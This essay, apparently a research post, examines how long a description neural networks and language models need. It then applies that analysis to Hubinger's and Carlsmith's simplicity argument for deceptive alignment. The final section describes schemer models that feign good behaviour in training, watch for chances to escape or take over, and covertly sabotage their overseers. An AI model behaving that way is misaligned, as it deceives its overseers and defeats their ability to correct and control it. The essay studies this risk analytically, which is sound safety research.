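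Extending the fitted formula to 175 billion parameters gives about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes, while 1 bit per parameter would give 22 gigabytes. Neither rule strictly applies to GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the fitted exponent is uncertain by 0.1 either way. A rough answer to the forum question is therefore tens of gigabytes. This is much shorter than 500 gigabytes but still thousands of times as long as the generous ten-megabyte estimate for the program that produces AlphaZero.

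Qiu and colleagues compared parameter count with code length directly, using models of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens each. The raw weights take 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits each, and 400 million at 4 bits each. The prequential code was longer than the raw weights for ordinary web text, text split into single characters, and images. The requential code was shorter than the 4-bit file in all three cases, and used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. The prequential estimate of the model's share was also well above the requential length, so it was too high in these tests, though this isn't guaranteed in general.

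### Larger models with shorter codes

A larger language model does not always need a longer code. Qiu and colleagues compared models at the same loss, using the final loss of their smallest model as the target and measuring how many bits larger models needed to reach it. The code became shorter as the parameter count rose by two orders of magnitude. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach the target after fewer corrections from the teacher.

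Averaging the predictions of several networks gave the same result. Each network had 77 million parameters, so a group of eight had 616 million, and a file of its weights would be eight times as long as a single network's. Yet the group needed fewer bits than a single network to reach the single network's final loss.

These results compare the lengths of particular codes, and those lengths may not rank the models in the same order as their true complexities. Decoding a larger model's code takes more computation, and some of the saving in length may come from that. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that a large model could help encode a small model's training data, which might shorten the small model's code. The larger models' short codes are still upper bounds on their complexity, so the experiment refutes the inference from more parameters to a longer description, though it does not prove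 that the larger models are simpler than the small ones.

Models with the same number of parameters also differ greatly in code length when they are trained on different data. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 5 billion tokens of random strings, repeating strings, images or text. The requential code was short for both kinds of string, longer for images and longest for text. A file storing the parameters at 4 bits each would be equally long in all four cases. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because it has to include the unpredictable details of each.

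The epiplexity paper by Finzi and colleagues reports a similar pattern for text, chess games and images. The images held the most information in total, but more than 99 per cent of it was random detail, such as exact pixel values, and the models learned the least from them. In the paper's comparisons, the prequential estimate was typically several times the requential length, but the two usually ranked datasets similarly.

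Short codes also have a practical use. There are few short codes, so it is unlikely that one of them will fit a large body of text by luck. A model with a short code that predicts its training text well should therefore predict new text well too. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a guarantee whose largest term is

(L ln 2 / D) · log₂ V

in bits per token, where L is the length of the model's code, D is the number of training tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. With 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, a 4-bit file makes this term about 2.2 bits, which is nearly as large as a typical loss. A code of 1 bit per parameter reduces it to about 0.5 bits. Qiu and colleagues found that with requential codes the guarantee improves as models and data grow together, because the number of bits per parameter falls.

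Training repeatedly on the same text has the opposite effect. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its code grew fast enough to outweigh the improvement. The guarantee was best after about one pass. By then the model was memorising details of the training text, which lengthen its code without helping it predict new text.

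### What fine-tuning adds

Companies usually adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can change every weight in the model, but describing the new model may take very few extra bits if the original is already available.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the original model, the training program and the same 1,000 questions, and Alice uses prequential coding to send Bob the correct yes-or-no answers in 400 bits. Bob can then repeat the fine-tuning and get exactly the same model. Given what they already share, the new weights have a complexity of at most about 400 bits, whether there are a million of them or a trillion. If Bob doesn't have the questions, the bits needed to send them count as well.

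Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure of how much of this transmission the model turns into a general skill. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term is the prequential code length, where ℓ is the number of bits the model with weights θᵢ₋₁ needs to encode answer i before it trains on that answer. L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode an unseen answer. If that average is 0.1 bits, the excess description length in the example is 400 − 100 = 300 bits.

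Donoway and colleagues try to determine whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. If a model can already do the task and only needs to learn what the user wants, its loss may collapse after a few examples. The whole code might then take 120 bits, with an excess of only 20. They develop the idea with simple theoretical models and report that experiments in a companion paper confirmed that the two cases produce different patterns in the excess description length.

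Excess description length uses the finished model's loss on new examples, whereas the estimate for language models uses its loss on the training text. Excess description length therefore leaves out memorised details. If coin flips decide the 1,000 answers, sending them takes about 1,000 bits, and the finished model still needs about 1 bit for each new answer, so the excess is about zero. Yet if the model has memorised all the answers, its description must contain about 1,000 bits that no shorter program can supply. Donoway and colleagues also show that a rule that saves 1 bit but applies to only 1 per cent of cases adds 0.01 bits per example to the expected improvement. A model that has learned many rarely useful things can thus have a low excess description length and still need a long description.

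An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how many bits adapters stored after training on random sequences of tokens. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. Its true capacity may be higher, since the largest dataset gave the highest reading.

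Several smaller models had a reading of zero bits on the largest dataset, although their adapters had learned something. In one of these models, training taught the adapter the overall statistics of the tokens, which cut the code for unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits. The reading was still zero because the measure counted only training sequences whose code fell below 704 bits, and none did within the training limit.

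### Facts that don't compress

All the methods so far give upper bounds or estimates, which can't show that a model really needs a long description. Random data can, at least with very high probability. If a model helps to store some data, the data's complexity is at most that of the weights plus the bits still missing, so

K(weights) ≥ K(data) − L(data|weights) − c

where L(data|weights) is the length of the data when the model encodes it. This subtraction is safe, unlike the one in the prequential estimate. If L(data|weights) is too high, the result is a weaker lower bound, but still a correct one. And by the counting argument, the complexity of truly random data is almost certainly close to its full length.

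Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on datasets of increasing size, including uniformly random data. With random data there is nothing general to learn, so a model can improve only by memorising. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters holds 5.4 billion bits of random data, and its weights need a description of at least about that length. (This assumes truly random data, not the output of a pseudorandom generator with a short seed.)

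A model filled to capacity has little room for compression, since even 4 bits per parameter is only slightly more than the 3.6 it holds. Qiu and colleagues reached about 1 bit per parameter because training usually ends long before an ordinary language model is full, and because text has patterns that random data lacks. Morris and colleagues observed that on larger datasets models memorise until they are full and then begin to generalise, so they memorise less about particular examples.

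The capacity figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels with a different family of small networks and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. These figures measure how much particular networks store with particular training methods, so they are not general constants for converting a model's parameter count into its description length.

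The number of parameters multiplied by their precision is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the weights, and often a loose one. The gap depends on what the model has learned. Grammar, arithmetic and common patterns of reasoning may apply to billions of sentences, but the model has to store them only once. Unrelated facts each have to be stored separately. If birth dates are spread evenly over a century, each takes about 15 bits even when the person's name is given. A model that can recall a billion of them needs about 15 billion bits for the dates alone, and no code can make them much shorter.

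## Networks with spare parameters: whether training favours short descriptions

Even if a large network has a short description, training may have found it for some other reason. A simplicity prior helps predict what training will produce only if training behaves somewhat like one. Among functions that fit the data equally well, training would have to be far more likely to produce those with short descriptions.

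Training must favour some functions over others, because data alone never determine the next answer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions that turn each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Suppose a learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The 19^16 functions that fit are divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, so guessing that 0 gives 0 relies on a preference that didn't come from these data. Experience with earlier functions can't supply that preference either, because the same counting applies to predicting the next function.

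Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives more likely outcomes shorter descriptions. Whatever training favours is therefore "simple" in some code. To claim more, we need a measure of simplicity chosen without looking at what training favours.

### How spare capacity favours simple functions

The 2025 essay *From SLT to AIT* shows how a simplicity prior can arise without being built in. Suppose all programs exactly 1,000 bits long are equally probable, and a computer can do a certain job after reading 100 bits and ignores the rest. The other 900 bits can be anything, so at least 2^900 of the 2^1,000 programs do this job, a fraction of 2^−100. For a job that needs 900 bits, the fraction is only about 2^−900. Both fractions stay the same if every program is 2,000 bits long instead.

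Weights can be spare in a similar way. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero unless their combined input is positive. If a unit outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any values without affecting the network's output. A function that needs only a few working units leaves many weights free, so it can take up more of the space of possible weights. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) therefore studies the map from weight settings to the functions they compute.

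A general argument limits which functions can be common under random weights. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. A program that knows the network's layout and the distribution of the weights can work out these probabilities and give each function a codeword of about log₂ 1/P(f) bits. So

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(map) + c)

where K(map) is the length of the shortest description of the layout and the distribution. Adding a billion weights changes only a few digits of the layout, so it barely affects the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a practical version, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b), where K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and a and b depend on the map but not on the function.

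This bound implies that common functions are simple, but it still allows some simple functions to be rare. It also holds if all functions are equally likely, so we need experiments to show whether real networks favour simple functions.

### Experiments with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and about 2,000 weights. Storing the weights at 32 bits each takes about 64,000 bits, but any function the network computes can be described in at most 128 bits plus a constant.

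They set the weights at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one twice would be negligible. The rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one came up about 1 per cent of the time. If the same formula holds for the functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

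The researchers measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which finds repeated patterns in a string, as ordinary file compressors do. All the common functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger image-recognition network, where they measured complexity by how often a small change to an image changes its label.

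This is good evidence of a bias towards repetitive functions, but much weaker evidence of a bias towards short programs. A Lempel–Ziv method would barely compress a long, irregular stretch of Rule 30, although a 424-bit program prints it. A list of 128 outputs is too short to distinguish the two kinds of bias, since even that program is longer than the list.

### When the bias is too weak

To test whether a network's preference for simple functions explains its success, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of that preference in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 units, with a smooth S-shaped response instead of ReLU. They drew the weights from a bell curve and raised its width, σ, from 1 to 8. Large values of σ put the network in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from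 layer to layer and the bias towards simple functions weakens.

They then trained the networks to make no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 given answers, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks that started with σ = 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with σ = 8, but both did badly on very complex targets.

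Even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^−K, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion (2^40) times as likely as those of complexity 20. The training data then have to rule out an enormous number of complicated functions.

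At σ = 1, the totals were nearly equal. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), states that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions. Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. The networks again did worse on new images as the team widened the distribution of the weights or added layers. They could weaken the bias but found no way to make it much stronger than in an ordinary network.

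### Random weights and gradient descent

The probabilities so far come from setting weights at random, but nobody trains a useful network that way. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a few examples. Guess and check instead draws complete sets of random weights until one fits the examples. If random weights compute the target function with probability 2^−K, this takes about 2^K guesses. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes earlier proofs that the number of examples guess and check needs grows with K, however many weights the network has.

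If gradient descent tends to find the same functions as guess and check, the probabilities of functions under random weights can predict its results. Mingard and colleagues used these probabilities to predict how complex the functions found by the seven-input networks would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total probability of functions at that level under random weights by the chance that the best of those functions would fit the training examples. The predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found in 1,000 runs.

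Tests on images gave conflicting results. According to Pakman and colleagues, one group used at most 32 training images and found that guess and check produced worse networks than gradient descent. Another group used much more data and found that, in many models, most weight settings that fit the training data did about as well on new data as those found by gradient descent, or better.

Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between. They allowed each weight only two values, so their smallest network, with 75,958 weights, had 2^75,958 possible settings, too many for any computer to check. They used a method from physics that moves through the settings at random, with a bias away from any combination of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The strength of the bias needed for each combination shows how common that combination is.

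The advantage of gradient descent over a typical setting of the weights that fits the data generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 300 to 600. This suggests that both groups were right about their own conditions, and that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce. However, the largest network had only about 152,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a language model. Ebtekar and colleagues go further and argue that today's most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

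### The cost of copying a loop

A program can use a loop to repeat an instruction a thousand times with almost no extra length. An ordinary feed-forward network can't do this, because it uses each weight only once as an input passes through. A commenter on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019) concluded that such a network has to implement every step of a loop separately. Training would then have to find the same solution in many places at once.

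Suppose random weights give one layer the right behaviour with probability 2^−100. A network that needs a thousand such layers gets them all right with probability 2^−100,000. If it could reuse one layer, it would need only that layer and about 10 bits to specify when to stop, so the probability would be near 2^−110. The thousand-layer network still has a short description, since a program can write down one layer and copy it, but random weights almost never produce it. For such functions, probability under random weights follows the size of the computation written out in full much more closely than it follows K.

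This matters for world-models in particular, since the shortest description of a world is often a rule that runs for many steps. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, applies the same weights to every token, but it does so in parallel, so it can't feed one result back through the same weights. It can do this if it writes out intermediate steps and then reads them, which in principle lets it run any program.

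It is still unknown whether random weights in such a model give each program p a probability close to 2^−|p|. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that a prior over programs can imitate a prior over weights with little overhead, because a computer can simulate a network. The converse is probably false for many ways of turning parameters into functions. For example, there is no reason to expect polynomials with random coefficients to resemble random programs. The essay reports that the converse was harder to prove than expected even for transformers that write out their steps.

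### Musat's theorem

For networks that can loop, Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved an exact connection between small weights and short programs. A norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. Musat adds up the absolute values of the weights, each raised to a power p of at least 1, so p = 2 gives the familiar sum of squares. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. Then

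min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K / log₂ K

The minimum is over all looped networks of this kind that output a given string, and K is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The same formula holds for networks that compute a given function.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has n non-zero weights. After removing the units that receive no input, at most about n units remain, so it takes about log₂ n bits to specify where each non-zero weight goes and a few more to state its value. The whole network can then be described in about n log₂ n bits, plus a smaller term proportional to n. Since every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, a network with a small norm can't have many of them, so its description is short.

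The other half turns a program into a network. A non-zero weight carries information through its position as well as its value. If it could be in any of 1,024 places, its position conveys 10 bits. Musat stores the program as a pattern of non-zero weights in a large grid of weights that are mostly zero. A fixed part of the network reads the grid and runs the program, looping for as long as necessary, so running time doesn't appear in the formula.

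For a string with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. The approach to the limit is slow, though, and at a million bits the construction in the proof uses about 375,000 non-zero weights in the grid.

The formula applies only to the smallest network that computes the function. A company's network might compute the same million-bit function with ten billion weights. For any particular network, only the first half of the proof applies, so its number of non-zero weights gives an upper bound on K. To infer a long description from a large network, one would have to show that no much smaller network could compute the same function.

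Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Musat shows that with a suitable penalty on the norm of the weights, the best possible network compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code. The theorem concerns only this overall optimum, which training may not reach.

It also doesn't show that random weights behave like random programs. Musat considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. For networks that don't loop, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest norm to the size of a circuit. A circuit needs a separate part for each step, so a long computation does raise the minimum norm for these networks.

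### Double descent

OpenAI's *deep double descent* reports that as a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises, then falls again. Statisticians traditionally expected a model with too many parameters to fit the accidents of its training data and do badly on new data. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the network is just large enough to fit the whole training set. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* reports that this peak is much higher when some of the training labels are wrong.

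The simplest case is linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of the input by a coefficient and adding the products. The tutorial *double descent* explains that when there are as many coefficients as training examples, exactly one model fits the data, and it can predict terribly. With more coefficients, many models fit, and standard gradient descent finds the one whose coefficients have the smallest norm, which often predicts well.

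Suppose the right answer is always zero, but the only training example is wrongly labelled 0.5. Each input has 100 features, each +1 or −1 at random. A model that uses only the first feature needs a coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5 to fit the example, so it is wrong by 0.5 on every new input. A model that uses all 100 features can spread the error across them, fitting the example with coefficients of 0.005 or −0.005. On a new input, most of the contributions cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.05.

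Double descent is not universal. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that it disappears if training stops as soon as performance on held-out data stops improving. Double descent also depends on assumptions about the parameters, according to work by Polson and Sokolov that Chicago Booth describes. In their example, a two-parameter rule that adds 4 each time and a four-parameter cubic equation both fit the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. A Bayesian comparison favours the rule because the cubic spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. But tight limits on the extra parameters reduce this disadvantage. The penalty on a model therefore depends on how freely its parameters can vary, which can't be determined by counting them.

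### Hubinger's reading

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger argued from double descent that, among networks that fit the training data perfectly, larger ones are simpler. He reasoned that larger networks do better on new data and that, by Occam's razor, the only explanation is that they found simpler functions. He suspected that their Kolmogorov complexity would be lower if one could count only the "essential complexity", but he didn't think their full Kolmogorov complexity was lower, because weights contain a lot of noise.

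In his 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he used the same curve to argue against the speed prior, which also penalises computation. A network's size limits how much it can compute, so he treated the smallest network that fits the data as the one a speed prior would choose. On a graph for translation models, this network was at the peak, where performance on new text was worst. He concluded that real data follow a simplicity prior and that favouring fast models would lead to poor generalisation.

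Parameter count is a reasonable rough limit on computation in a feed-forward network, which uses each weight once, but a bad one for a looped network or a language model that can write out a thousand intermediate steps. Parameters also limit storage. A network at the threshold has barely enough room to memorise the wrong labels, so the peak may come from a shortage of memory or freedom rather than computing time. In the regression example, both models only multiply and add, yet the small one does ten times worse.

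A typical speed prior also does not always favour the smallest network that fits. If the penalty for t steps is log₂ t bits, a network that computes twice as much is penalised by only one more bit, so the prior favours it whenever its description is at least two bits shorter. The peak is evidence against minimising computation alone, but it is little evidence for or against a prior that weighs time against length.

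The regression example also shows that better performance doesn't by itself establish that a model has a shorter description. The larger model predicts better, but its coefficients have to match the pattern of +1s and −1s in the training example. If the features are random, specifying that pattern takes about 100 bits that the one-feature model doesn't need, unless the training input is already available. Calling a model simpler just because it performs better would be an instance of Carlsmith's trivial simplicity.

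Qiu and colleagues found more direct evidence that larger models can be simpler. Among models of equal loss, the larger ones had shorter measured code lengths. Hubinger predicted that if training considered functions in order of simplicity instead of network size, double descent would disappear and the first function to fit the data would generalise best. Mingard and colleagues came close to testing this by discarding every function above a chosen level of complexity. Error on new inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further steadily harmed a learner that picked at random, but hardly affected the strongly biased network. These results agree with Hubinger's prediction, though only for seven-input functions and a Lempel–Ziv measure of complexity.

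### Small weights or short programs

Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* suggested that people who call networks "simple" confuse smoothness with a short description. A short program can draw a square wave, even though the wave jumps abruptly between two values. A random walk moves only in small steps, but recording the direction of every step takes many bits. Penalising large weights makes a function smoother but doesn't necessarily shorten its description. Rounding the weights does shorten it, without making the function smoother. If gradient descent favours smooth functions, arguments about short programs may not apply to it.

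The regression example supports this objection. Spreading one coefficient of 0.5 over 100 features reduces the sum of squares from 0.25 to 0.0025, but lengthens the description by about 100 bits. Musat's theorem can connect small weights to short descriptions because its weights can't shrink below δ. If δ were 0.5 in this example, the model that fits with the smallest sum of squares would use a single feature. Practical networks also have limited precision, but it is usually fine enough to allow plenty of spreading. So the commenter is right that, in ordinary training, a preference for small weights doesn't establish a preference for short programs.

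Noise in training also favours some functions over others. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) analyses an idealised version of training in which the weights also move at random. The weights spend more time near functions that change little when the weights move, which often favours networks in which many parts do nothing. In one limiting case, the network ends up outputting zero for every input, even though other functions have a much lower loss. This function is about as simple as possible, but no capable agent could consist of it, so a bias towards simplicity is useful only if the data can overcome it.

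### Weight-space volume as a number of bits

Recent work makes the link between spare parameters and description length more precise. If one in 2^1,000 of the possible weight settings gives nearly the same predictions as some good network on every input, then specifying that region of weight space takes about 1,000 bits.

*From SLT to AIT* turns this into a guarantee for a learner that averages the predictions of all weight settings, counting more heavily those that have predicted well so far. Over any amount of data, the learner's total error exceeds that of the good network by at most those 1,000 bits, plus an allowance for the word "nearly". The guarantee holds even if the new data differ in kind from the training data. However, it applies to averaging over all weight settings, and gradient descent finds just one.

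Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters, measures how fast the region of matching parameter settings shrinks as we demand a closer match. This rate is called the learning coefficient, λ. If all of a model's d parameters matter separately, λ is d/2, and describing the model well enough for n examples takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. That is ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, the same as Hutter's estimate for each constant of physics. Redundant parameters make λ smaller, and the description then takes about λ log₂ n bits. With a million parameters and a million examples, it takes about 10 million bits if every parameter matters, but only about 20,000 if λ is 1,000. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that neural networks have a two-part code whose extra length depends on a local version of this coefficient.

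In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the model's share of a prequential code, which researchers also use to estimate how many bits a language model has learned. They proved that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the average of this quantity is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The result doesn't strictly bound K for any single network, because it concerns an average and uses a code suited to the weights that the training method tends to produce. On two standard collections of photographs, the measure had correlations of 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training images and new ones.

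### When more data pay for a longer model

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks trade description length against prediction in the same way as a two-part code. For N examples, the code chooses the model with the smallest value of

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and D(p) is the average number of bits per label that it wastes compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities.

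Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and its shape was a better clue that took longer to describe. If a colour rule takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1, the colour rule gives the shorter total up to 4,500 examples, and the shape rule does after that. They found that the networks switched from one kind of clue to another in the same order as the best two-part code.

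Some images also carried a small watermark that helped to predict the label. Using it meant memorising many arbitrary patterns, so it shortened the total description only with still more data, and a network that relied on it could fail on images from elsewhere. A preference for short descriptions therefore delays learning complicated regularities, useful or not, but doesn't prevent it. Similarly, if a world-model takes a billion bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per token, the savings equal the length of its description after 100 billion tokens, about a third of the text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

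## The simplicity argument for deceptive models: what the world-model contributes

Once a world-model improves the fit to the training data enough to justify its description length, many different agents could use it and perform equally well. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger asked which of these agents training would find. He was worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a model a schemer. He gives about a 25 per cent chance that developers would produce one if they used standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

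A deceptive model behaves in training exactly as a well-intentioned one would, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other. Hubinger concluded that the outcome depends on what else training favours. For half of the talk, he assumed that the outcome depends on the particular path a training run takes. For the other half, which includes the simplicity argument, he assumed that all runs converge on much the same model, and that simplicity and speed largely determine which one.

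### Three ways to obey

Hubinger compared three kinds of model, all of which fully understand what their designers want. An internally aligned model has the designers' goal built into it. A corrigibly aligned model has an instruction to find out what the designers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and works out that it should please its designers for now.

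He borrowed an analogy from another AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris. Three people follow the Bible to the letter: Jesus because he already wants what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. There is only one possible Jesus and a few possible Luthers, who might rely on different copies of the Bible. But there is a Pascal for almost anything a person could want, since the fear of hell would make all of them obey. If there are more Pascals, it should take fewer bits to pick one out.

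Hubinger then made the argument more concrete by dividing a model into a world-model W, an optimisation procedure O that finds ways to achieve goals, and a goal G. The length of the whole description is roughly

K(model) ≈ K(W) + K(O) + K(G|W)

The last term is conditional on W because a goal can refer to things that the world-model already represents. Every candidate has to understand the world and plan well, so Hubinger assumed that all of them have essentially the same W and O. If A is the aligned model's goal and D is the deceptive model's, the prior odds are

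P(deceptive) / P(aligned) = 2^(K(A|W) − K(D|W))

Neither W nor O appears in the result. Suppose the world-model takes 7 billion bits, the optimisation procedure a million, the aligned goal 80 and the deceptive goal 30. The prior probabilities of the aligned and deceptive models are then about 2^−7,001,000,080 and 2^−7,001,000,030. The second is 2^50 times the first, and the ratio would be the same if the world-model took seven bits or seven trillion.

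The world-model terms cancel only when the models being compared share the same world-model. Compared with a small model that has none, either agent has a 7-billion-bit disadvantage under the prior, which only better predictions can make up. The length of the world-model's description therefore affects whether training produces a capable agent, but not which goals that agent has.

After setting aside W and O, Hubinger compared the simplest goal each kind of model could have. An internally aligned model has to contain a full description of the designers' goal. A corrigibly aligned model needs a reliable way to locate that goal in its world-model. A deceptive model can have whatever long-term goal is simplest. The first two descriptions get longer as the designers' goal gets more complicated, and the third doesn't, so Hubinger expected the deceptive model to have the shortest description if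 the designers' goal is sufficiently complicated.

### What a model works out as it runs

Two listeners thought this left something out. One was the listener who objected that the model "should be larger". The other suggested that the deceptive model is "strictly more complex", since it needs its own goals and also a model of the training process. Hubinger replied to the second that a deceptive model has to do more computation, but that this doesn't make it more complex, because weights, which are fixed once training ends, are different from activations, which the network computes afresh for each input.

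He used the example of a duckling that has to learn to care about its mother. If it is internally aligned, its weights have to specify what a mother is as part of its goal. If it is deceptive, its goal can be something else. It acts as if it cares about its mother because it has worked out from its general knowledge that its trainers want it to, and that conclusion exists only in its activations.

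This answer is correct for Kolmogorov complexity. Anything the model computes from W, O and G adds at most a constant to its description length, by the inequality for computed outputs. The listeners were in effect counting the deceptive model's knowledge twice, once in the world-model and again when the model draws a conclusion from it.

The answer is less certain for an actual network, because activations come from weights. A feed-forward network can't loop, so ten more steps of reasoning could require ten more layers' worth of weights. The extra steps would need no additional weights only if the parts that already do the model's planning could also do this reasoning, as Hubinger assumed.

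According to Carlsmith, the extra reasoning involves deciding that performing well serves the model's goal, repeatedly checking whether it is time to escape or take over, and perhaps sabotaging the overseers' work without getting caught. The model could save time by storing the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it again for every input, but the stored conclusion would take up weights and so add to the description. Carlsmith also points out that training might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, leaving a model that simply tries to do well.

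### What it costs to point at a goal

Hubinger argued that a deceptive model's goal is simpler, but he didn't estimate by how much. Carlsmith estimated the difference, mostly by counting the parameters a network needs (parameter simplicity) rather than measuring the length of a rewritten program.

He first estimated how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to represent many complicated concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness, with roughly a trillion parameters. If at most 1 per cent of those parameters represent such concepts, and the model represents at least 10,000 of them, then each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Even if a deceptive model's goal needed only one parameter, leaving honesty out of that goal would save at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model's total.

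Even this is too high, because a deceptive model has to know what honesty is to fake it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the relevant measure as "description complexity given a good world model", the K(G|W) of the formula. The goal only has to point at a concept already in the world-model. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who has learned both concepts, the instruction "pursue that" seems about equally short for either.

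Some pointers could still be longer than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts, with pleasure at number 15, which takes 4 bits to write, and wabi-sabi at number 125,355, which takes 17. If the designers' goal were at number 12,634 and some suitable long-term goal were among the first hundred, the deceptive model's pointer would be about 7 bits shorter. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to make the simplicity argument, though he doubts that networks store concepts in anything like a list.

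To bound the saving, he supposed that the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own number, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the pointer to the designers' goal is of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a deceptive model can save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

The number of concepts is very generous, allowing more than a thousand per parameter. It makes sense only if most concepts are combinations of simpler ones. An unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and a pointer to one of them takes 19 bits.

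### Why fifty bits can be both trivial and enormous

Under a strict 2^−|p| prior, a 50-bit difference in length changes the odds by a factor of about 10^15, even if 50 bits is only one twenty-billionth of the model. This is because the odds depend on the difference between the two lengths, not their ratio.

| Concepts a goal could point at | Bits in an average pointer | Share of a trillion parameters | Largest prior odds in favour of deception |
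|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 13 | one 75-billionth | 10,000 to 1 |
| 500,000 | about 19 | one 53-billionth | 500,000 to 1 |
| 2^50 | 50 | one 20-billionth | 10^15 to 1 |

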